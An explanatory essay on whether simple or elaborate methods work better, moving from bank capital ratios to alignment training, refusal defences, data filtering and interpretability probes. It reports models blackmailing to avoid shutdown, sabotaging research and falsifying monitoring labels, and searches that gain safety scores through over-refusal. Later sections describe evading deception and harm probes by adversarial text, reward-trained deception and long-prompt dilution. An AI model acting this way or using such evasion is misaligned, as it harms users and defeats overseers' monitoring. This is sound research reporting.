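A bank's capital is money from its owners that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital, $50 billion in government bonds and $50 billion in loans. Its leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, is 4%. International rules also use a risk-weighted ratio, which divides capital by total assets after weighting each asset by its riskiness. If bonds have a weight of zero and loans a weight of 50%, the bank has $25 billion of risk-weighted assets and a risk-weighted ratio of 16%.

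The risk-weighted ratio uses more information, but someone has to estimate the weights. Since the 1990s, regulators have allowed large banks to do much of this estimation with their own models. Haldane and Madouros estimate that a large bank's calculations could involve several million numbers. A typical model of loan losses uses 20 to 30 years of data, which may cover only one financial crisis.

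Haldane and Madouros then tested which ratio better predicted bank failures in the 2008 crisis. They studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government help. Leverage ratios were significantly lower in the failed banks than in the survivors, by 1.2 percentage points on average, while risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the two groups.

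For some 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, the result was the opposite. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk may be easier to model in small banks. They also suggest that American banks, which already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, may have responded by choosing riskier assets. If so, the leverage ratio predicted failure less well in the United States because banks had changed their behaviour in response to it.

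They also varied the number of banks used to fit a model in the American data. With 100 banks, a model with five indicators predicted other failures less well than any one of those indicators alone, and less well than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still predicted less well than a single indicator, the share of assets that a bank held in cash, bank deposits and government bonds. The comparison slightly favours the single indicator, because a regulator in 2006 would not have known which one to pick.

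Both capital ratios can mislead when banks try to look safe. If the bank in the example adopts a model that halves the weight on its loans, its risk-weighted ratio doubles to 32% even though nothing about the bank has changed, while its leverage ratio stays at 4%. If it instead sells all its bonds and lends the money out, it has twice as many loans that could go bad. Its risk-weighted ratio reflects the added risk by falling to 8%, but its leverage ratio stays at 4%.

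Each ratio helps regulators catch manipulation that the other misses, which is a good reason to use both. Haldane and Madouros recommended putting them on a more equal footing, though they thought the leverage ratio should take priority for the largest banks if regulators had to rank the two. In its response, *Leverage ratio review interim report*, the Building Societies Association, a group of British mortgage lenders, objected that making the leverage ratio the main constraint would encourage firms to take more risk, and that some of the banks that failed in the crisis had not been highly leveraged. British regulators still defend the simple rule. According to GRIP's *Relaxing bank leverage rules carries real risk, BoE warns*, Bank of England deputy governor Sam Woods called further relaxation of leverage rules highly risky.

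### Do the same conditions hold for alignment?

Simple rules do best when there is little relevant data for each number that a complex rule must estimate. They can do better when conditions change, as long as what they rely on stays the same. When people have an incentive to cheat, simple rules do better if the complex rule has inputs that people can manipulate, but a simple rule may ignore something important that people can manipulate instead. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), an article by Armstrong, Green and Andreas Graefe, similarly concludes that caution matters most when a situation is uncertain and complex and the forecaster is likely to be biased.

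Alignment developers can generate millions of examples, much as the Walmart contestants had thousands of related series, so an elaborate method may well outperform a simple one on requests that resemble those examples. But more data reduces variance without removing bias. If the baker bought 1,000 weeks of records from another shop whose sales averaged 125, the variance of her estimate would fall below 1, but the estimate would still be 15 loaves too high. Data are scarce on models with a real opportunity to escape oversight and on future models with abilities that no current model has. Staged versions of these situations may differ from the real thing in ways that matter.

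The forecasting evidence supports using simple alignment methods when data are scarce and conditions are changing, but only if developers know something that will still be true in the new conditions, as Dawes's experts knew that students with good grades are more likely to succeed. "Ask a person before doing anything irreversible" may remain a good rule, though a model trained to follow it might not recognise an irreversible action in an unfamiliar setting.

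Dawes's results apply more directly to the narrower choice of how much weight to give each of several reward signals. A developer who sets these weights by comparing finished models gets only one observation from each training run. At 15 to 20 observations per signal, five signals would require 75 to 100 runs. A developer with ten runs probably cannot estimate the best weights and might do as well with equal ones. However, Dawes was combining measures to make a prediction, while training pushes a language model toward responses that score well on the combination. A modest change in weights can then have a large effect, as in the invented example of thumbs-up ratings and flattery.

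Training is more like Markowitz's formula than like predicting grades, because training and the formula both search for whatever looks best by an imperfect estimate. Both therefore tend to pick options that the estimate overrates. Equal division avoids this problem because it involves no search, but a developer can't train a model without searching. Developers are more like the investors who kept a complex method but banned negative holdings, a constraint that usually improved its results on later data. The KL penalty in RLHF is a similar constraint.

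The evidence from banks favours testing AI models with several measures that have different weaknesses, and leaving some of those measures out of training. The leverage ratio predicted failures among the largest banks when no international rule set a minimum ratio. A simple check on a model's behaviour may likewise work well until developers reward the model for passing it.

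## Have plain alignment training methods generalised better than elaborate ones?

Elaborate methods have generalised better than plain ones in several recent comparisons, mostly because they gave the model information that the plain method left out. Elaborate methods that added no such information have a weaker record. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a later model on similar dilemmas almost eliminated the blackmail, but that model still misbehaved in other situations. A more elaborate way of preparing the training data worked better.

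### Teaching the reasons as well as the answer

The simplest way to correct bad behaviour is to train the model on examples of behaving well in the same kind of situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option 22% of the time across three test scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a similar temptation and fine-tuned it on them, but the rate fell only to 15%.

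In these transcripts the model tended to ignore the temptation rather than explain why giving in would be wrong. The researchers therefore generated new responses while instructing the model to be open and honest and to leave final decisions to people, then deleted those instructions before training. The model discussed the ethics of the situation more often in the new responses, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, about 85 million tokens, the rate fell to about 1%.

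Kutasov and colleagues then matched that result with only 3 million tokens of very different text, conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice. The model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. A model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on the staged temptations.

The low score after training on advice is also easier to trust. A model trained on near-copies of a test may have learned only how to behave in that test, but the advice is so unlike the test that an improvement probably reflects something more general. Anthropic's released models fit this explanation. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. However,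 the two models differ in many other ways.

The method that failed had the simpler statement, since "train on examples of resisting temptation" nearly covers it. Producing the advice took six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character it wants the model to have, into sections.
2. Invent a scenario for a section.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
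4. Have Claude improve that message.
5. Generate a reply, with hidden instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude rewrite the reply to fit the relevant section more closely.

The researchers tested two of these steps by leaving them out. Without step 4, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Without step 6, the final rewrite, it rose to 19%, which erased 18 of the 21 points by which the full procedure had improved on the original model. A developer who dropped a step without testing the effect could therefore have lost most of the improvement.

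The elaborate method's mechanism is about as simple as the plain one's. Both end in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and people can read the finished text before training starts. None of the six steps has to keep running while the model trains. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could merge some of the steps, which would make the method shorter to describe because a model would do more of the work.

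Other additions helped too. Some experiments began with a model that had received only pretraining. Training it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, before a small amount of chat training, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This starting rate is not comparable with the 22% above, because Sonnet 4 had already been fully trained. In a reinforcement learning experiment, results on the staged temptations improved faster when the researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary harmful requests. The benefits of the methods added up, and the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

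These results all come from one company, mostly from its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale. New scenarios also keep revealing new problems. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI, and coaching whistleblowers.

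### Adding a stage before fine-tuning

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared a longer training process with a shorter one. The longer process adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on synthetic documents about its "model spec", a statement of how its developers want it to behave. The model is then fine-tuned on examples of that behaviour.

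They first used a toy problem to show what the extra stage does. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Both rules fitted the conversations equally well, as "get the coin" and "go right" both fitted the training in the video game, and the documents determined which rule each copy learned.

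The same approach worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues had models act as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and could prevent it by doing harm. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools, very unlike this test. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning about the spec, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

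The longer method also had more text to learn from. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the midtraining documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Midtraining helped at every size, and midtrained models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to match fine-tuning alone. In one of the two models, however, fine-tuning on written reasoning caught up when there were enough examples. Both methods then came close to zero, so the test was too easy to distinguish them. The evidence for the extra stage is therefore strongest when good examples are scarce.

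Li and colleagues also varied the spec itself, which comes closer to testing whether a simple target generalises better. All three versions contained the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the reasons for them, and one expanded them into many detailed rules. Although each version had the same amount of training text, both longer versions produced less misalignment than the rules alone.

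With the bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. The rate in one model was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

### Taking parts out of RLHF

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shortens training by dropping RLHF's separate reward model, so it tests a simpler mechanism. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO outperformed RLHF with PPO. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites that result, and also notes that PPO needs a value network and is sensitive to its settings.

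Later work has been less favourable to DPO. Lin and colleagues found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that DPO's implied reward was less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning showed more potential than DPO, and warns that DPO can generalise poorly when the preference data cover too narrow a range of responses.

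This is probably because DPO, in its basic form, learns from a fixed collection of responses. As training changes the model, it begins to write responses unlike any in the collection, and the data contains no judgments of them. RLHF has less of this problem because its reward model scores fresh responses throughout training. Developers can run DPO in rounds, with fresh responses each time, but this makes it less simple.

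Fresh responses may not fully explain why methods that generate new data do better than methods that don't. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports controlled experiments that identified the explicit reward model as a substantial factor. The paper proposes training the language model on the probability that one response is better, for example 88%, instead of only on which response won. This keeps the benefit of a reward model without the full reinforcement learning loop.

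DPO's mathematical justification also assumes that the ideal RLHF model would itself favour the responses that people prefer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent only if this assumption holds, and reports that it is often false in practice. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected answer 50%. If training changes these to 4% and 40%, DPO's loss falls because the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has risen. But the trained model is still ten times as likely to write the rejected answer.

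This example doesn't clearly favour RLHF. If the two answers' scores differ by 2 points and *β* is 1, the ideal RLHF model multiplies the preferred answer's relative probability by about 7.4, which also isn't enough to overcome odds of 50 to 1. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes adding constraints to RLHF, so its proposed fix is more complex than either method.

DPO and training with a separate reward model both learn from limited and noisy preferences, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls generalisation beyond those preferences the central risk for each. The comparisons suggest that the reward model helped, though it can also fail. DPO's simpler design gives programmers fewer parts to break, but it also seems to make DPO somewhat less accurate on responses that its data do not cover.

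### Rating 1,601 methods for complexity

A comparison of two methods can't separate the effect of complexity from the effects of their other differences. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covers many more methods, because AI agents invented them. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They read earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

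Each method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method scored zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. Agents could see one another's results and build on them for up to two days.

Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the complexity of each method's mechanism from 1 to 100, using only its written description. A single standard training step with default settings scored at most 15, two or three components combined scored 36 to 60, and six or more components interacting over several stages scored above 80.

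The agents' methods grew more complex over time for all ten failures, and more complex methods tended to score higher. But the correlation weakened or reversed when the researchers compared methods from the same stage of a run. Suppose early methods have an average complexity rating of 30 and an average score of 10, while late methods have a rating of 60 and a score of 25. Across the whole run, more complex methods would seem to work better, even if complexity made no difference among the early methods or among the late ones. The agents might instead have improved because they read one another's results.

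Comparing methods from the same stage could also hide a real benefit of added complexity. Suppose one agent adds a useful part and the others copy it. Every agent's score rises, but the methods are now about equally complex, so comparing them would not reveal the part's effect. Measuring that effect would require restricting which parts the agents could use and seeing how well they did.

Elaborate methods beat plain ones in an experiment on sycophancy by Chen and colleagues. On one benchmark of social flattery, the best method using only supervised fine-tuning on public data achieved 1.5% of the possible improvement. The figure rose to 12.9% when agents could also train the model to imitate an adjusted version of itself, and to 33.3% with no restrictions. The best unrestricted method created the model's "teacher" by shifting the model's internal activations away from sycophancy. However,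 the researchers did only one run of each kind and did not repeat the held-out test for these methods.

The complexity ratings also don't show which methods generalise best, because Chen and colleagues compared them with scores on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. They tested generalisation separately. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Using several different benchmarks to develop a method may therefore matter more for generalisation than keeping the method simple.

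The strongest result for plain methods came from a different part of the study. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint, or saved version, of the more capable Opus 4.8. They could create training data but not change the training method. Their best dataset, from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, had about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data. It brought the checkpoint to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues contrast this with two published training pipelines for open models, which used about 300,000 preference pairs and over 1.4 million human comparisons.

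The contrast probably makes alignment seem to need less data than it does. The checkpoint had already received some training on alignment-relevant examples, and the larger pipelines started from different models. The agents also aimed directly for a good audit result and kept the best of many attempts. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The dataset is simple, but a developer with another model might have to repeat the search to find a dataset that works as well.

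In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude outperformed human researchers and came close to a perfect score in five days. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports mixed results on held-out mathematics and coding tasks. When the researchers applied the most effective method to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training, it brought no statistically significant improvement.

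The method may still have had a small effect that the test could not detect, but the search more likely overfitted the method to the original experiment. A long search can overfit a short method too, so the failure in production is a better argument for held-out tests than for simplicity.

### Safety by refusing more

An automated search for safer models can also raise its score by making the model refuse more requests. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents work for a week on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. They rejected 73 versions, 69 of which refused too much. The best version they allowed scored 21.6, while a rejected one scored 48.0, so without the rule the search would have selected a less useful model.

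The same problem affects one of the simplest safety methods, which is to start the model's answer with a refusal and let it continue. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used this fixed prefix as a baseline for their own method, AlignBeam. AlignBeam blends the model's choice of opening words with that of a smaller, well-aligned model, completes three candidate answers, and has a judge model pick the safest. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model with no safety training refused requests under each method. Higher is better for AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful requests, and lower is better for JBB-Benign and OR-Bench-Hard, which contain harmless ones.

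| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench | JBB-Benign | OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Instruction to be safe | 15.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 14.7% |
| Fixed refusal prefix | 97.7% | 82.0% | 29.0% | 23.7% |
| Separate filter on responses | 99.4% | 98.2% | 39.0% | 34.6% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 79.6% | 26.0% | 22.3% |

These figures count answers that contain phrases such as "I cannot". A separate judge model rated 99.0% of the answers given with the fixed prefix on AdvBench as safe. That rating doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and the prefix also nearly tripled refusals on JBB-Benign.

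AlignBeam did little better than the prefix on this model. It refused slightly fewer harmless requests, but also slightly fewer harmful ones. On JBB-Benign, the difference was only three of the 100 prompts. AlignBeam also made the model about five times slower. Chawla and colleagues have a stronger case against the separate filter, which refused many more harmless requests than AlignBeam.

Both methods act at the start of an answer, and there is no good evidence that either is robust against a determined attacker. On a set of attacks that spread a harmful request over several sentences, AlignBeam raised refusals only from 13.3% to 19.7%. The researchers tested single prompts and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. They also found that one mathematics model first refused and then answered the harmful question anyway, until AlignBeam controlled more of its opening words.

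In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to judge better when to refuse, using what they call "extremely simplified" reinforcement learning. People label each training prompt only as harmful or harmless. The model reasons about a prompt before answering, and training rewards it for refusing harmful prompts and penalises it for refusing harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 200 training steps were enough for substantial gains, and that the method improved resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks while reducing unnecessary refusals.

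This method needs only simple labels, but its mechanism has many parts. It uses PPO with a value model, a reward model for helpfulness, and checks on each answer's format and on whether the answer is a refusal. Some of these parts prevent the failure seen with the fixed prefix. If training rewarded only refusals, a model could earn the full reward by refusing everything.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

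Developers can also try to prevent harm by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The method is easy to describe and rests on the simple argument that a model can't explain what it has never learned. It is harder to carry out, because the filter has to sort an enormous amount of text in several stages.

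The researchers tested robustness by trying to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Existing safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. This is good evidence that a method with a simple safety argument can withstand tampering, which is a severe form of optimisation pressure.

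But the argument covers only what the model has learned. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool, so O'Brien and colleagues recommended combining filtering with other defences. Filtering is also much less suited to problems such as deception. A model needs to understand deception to recognise a fraud or summarise a novel, so developers cannot remove every text that mentions it.

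Filtering also withholds knowledge from users with a good reason to need it, such as vaccine researchers. In July 2026 Anthropic described a more elaborate alternative called modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules that can be switched on or off. A developer could then offer that knowledge to selected users without training a second model. The safety argument would need two more assumptions: that the modules contain all of the dangerous knowledge, and that nobody switches them on without permission.

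## Have simple tools for reading and steering models lasted?

A developer who confined dangerous knowledge to separate modules would want to check inside the rest of the model for leaks. Chris Leong's 2023 list of simple successes consists mostly of tools for looking inside models or changing what happens there. Researchers have since tested several of these tools, so we can treat the list as a forecast and compare it with the results. The tools that held up best learn from examples labelled by people, and simplicity did not predict well which tools those would be.

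When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, for example that the text is harmful. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can measure activations along a direction to read the model, or push them along it to steer the model.

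### Looking for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search tries to find what a model knows without using any correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Write out a yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Use a linear probe to turn each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true.
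4. Adjust the probe's weights until the two probabilities are consistent and confident, as *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) puts it.

For each question, training minimises

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5, which favor neither answer, give 0.25. The argument for the method was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would be this consistent.

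Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this argument was wrong. A probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It only has to give probabilities of 1 and 0 for every question in one group, and 0 and 1 for every question in the other. The loss therefore can't distinguish truth from any other such property.

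The proof shows that such probes can exist, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. When the prompt only hinted at Alice's views, nearly half of the probes still learned them for the relevant questions. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

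Contrast-consistent search had worked well on ordinary prompts, probably because truth was the most prominent difference between the two versions of each question. A standard technique that finds the direction in which activations vary most, without using consistency, did about 97–98% as well in the original experiments. The short, appealing safety argument for contrast-consistent search therefore had little to do with why it worked. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble separating a model's knowledge from its representation of someone else's beliefs.

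### Sparse autoencoders

Models appear to represent more concepts than a layer has numbers, or "activations", so each activation responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It converts the activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero for any given token, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt version and the number of active features. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They name each feature afterwards, usually by having a language model describe the text that activates it.

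It is hard to check whether these features are the ones a model uses, because nobody has a list of the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

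Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features are useful anyway in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained ordinary probes and similar classifiers on the raw activations, and other probes on up to 128 of the autoencoder's features. The feature-based probes did better on only 2.2% of the tasks. The researchers had expected them to help when examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, but they brought no average improvement in those conditions.

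One of their examples shows how a feature with a clear name can mislead. A feature for "living room" detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

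Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a safety task at Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in them. They trained probes to recognise prompts with harmful intent, then tested the probes on new datasets and on jailbreaks not seen in training. They also added prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on the new material. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, while those that used about 20 could fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. The team put fundamental research on sparse autoencoders aside for the time being.

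In this experiment, Smith and colleagues expected the simpler learned rule to be more robust. They thought a rule that depended on a few meaningful concepts would ignore accidental patterns in the training data, while an ordinary probe, with thousands of weights, could pick them up. Instead, the ordinary probe generalised better. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that this was evidence against their expectation and only weak evidence about sparse autoencoders, since even perfect features might not make a probe generalise better. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if linear probes succeed at an important task and sparse autoencoders fail, that is still evidence against the autoencoders.

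The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. An ordinary probe also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information before anyone restricted the number of features. A short rule built from better features might have done well.

Sparse autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues find accidental patterns in their data, such as formatting that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries, then found that they could have made them with an ordinary probe. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried harder to find a good simple alternative.

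### Pushing a model in a chosen direction

Activation addition steers a model without further training. A researcher runs the model on text that expresses a concept, saves the activations from one layer, and adds them to the activations when the model responds to another prompt. A common refinement, difference in means, averages the activations over many texts that express the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't.

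*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. For steering, another language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made it 0.

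| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
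| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |

No method detected concepts better than difference in means, which needs only two averages and a subtraction. The test was fairly easy, though, since counting words did nearly as well. For steering, asking the model in words to include the concept worked best. Pushing harder along a direction always made the model worse at following the user's instruction.

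The linear probe ranked near the top in detection and near the bottom in steering. A probe can detect a concept from any signal that tends to accompany it, whether or not the model relies on that signal when writing. Accurate detection is therefore weak evidence that a developer has found something they can control.

*AxBench* may have understated how well sparse autoencoders can steer models. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named features by matching them to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. When the tags came from several of the sites, steering scored close to LoRA. Prompting remained better, and it also improved with the new names, probably because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering controlled damage to the model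 and think it is more useful for research than in products.

### Can a probe detect deception?

Leong also listed a lie detector by Pacchiardi and colleagues that uses only the model's replies. It follows a suspicious answer with a series of questions and feeds the replies to logistic regression, which adds or subtracts a learned amount for each one and converts the total into a probability that the model lied. Leong was impressed that the detector worked on models other than the one used to build it. Most newer detectors apply logistic regression to the model's internal activations instead, which makes them linear probes.

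Linear probes for deception score very well on familiar data but can fail on other kinds of deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told four models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. A linear probe distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. Kumar then tested the probes on two other kinds of deception, lying while playing a character and contradicting what the model appeared to believe. In the largest model, the probe trained on factual lies scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. The second score is much worse than guessing, because when an honest answer was compared with a deceptive one, the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive about 85% of the time.

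Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow, but the published scores support this only for the largest model. The average score across all six ways of training on one kind and testing on another is between 0.53 and 0.58 for the three smaller models and 0.42 for the largest.

The probes also failed when the writing style changed. When the largest model wrote like a pirate or a poet, for example, its probe could do no better than chance. Adding four styles to the training data solved most of the problem, and that model's probe then scored an average of 0.983 on four other styles. The improved probe was still a weighted sum, so more varied examples made it more robust without making it more complex.

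It is less clear what the probes detect. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive factual examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probes classified these examples as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. They may have detected an intention to deceive, as Kumar suggests, or only the instruction to lie. If they detected only the instruction, they would be of little use against a model that lies without being told to.

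A smaller experiment in *Rift* (2026) has the same ambiguity. A probe trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies all followed one template, so the probe may have learned the template.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. Their best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind could have improved it by 0.108, though they calculated this after seeing which probes did best. They recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each. This is more complex than using one probe,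 and it still covers only the kinds of deception that developers anticipate.

Someone trying to evade a probe can do so in several ways. Kumar cites experiments in which adding specially chosen text to a prompt reduced a probe's detection rate to nearly zero. In another experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for deceiving while keeping its probe score low. The model kept deceiving, and the probe did no better than chance. The researchers did not test whether a new probe trained on the altered model could detect the deception.

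### What Google changed before using probes in Gemini

Probes are now good enough for some commercial uses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes based on this work. Because a probe uses activations the model already computes, it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a separate language model that checks each request.

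The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose it gives harmful tokens a score of 5 and ordinary tokens −1, and raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A request with 100 tokens of each kind averages 2 and triggers the alarm. If someone pastes the same 100 harmful tokens into 900,000 tokens of ordinary text, the average is almost exactly −1 and the request gets through.

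Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this, but then one misleading passage can get a harmless conversation flagged. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise, a probe that passes the activations through a small network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares the probe's error rates with those of two linear probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

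| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 75.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 19.7% |

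The averaging probe did reasonably well on short attacks, so a developer who tested only those would have had little warning that it failed on long ones. The selected probe worked on long prompts even though it was trained only on short ones. In this case, extra parts made a detector more robust because they addressed a specific weakness the researchers had identified.

Training on long prompts also cut the share of long attacks that one probe design missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues concluded that broad generalisation required both a better design and more varied data. They also got good results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the rest, about 8% of requests, to a language model.

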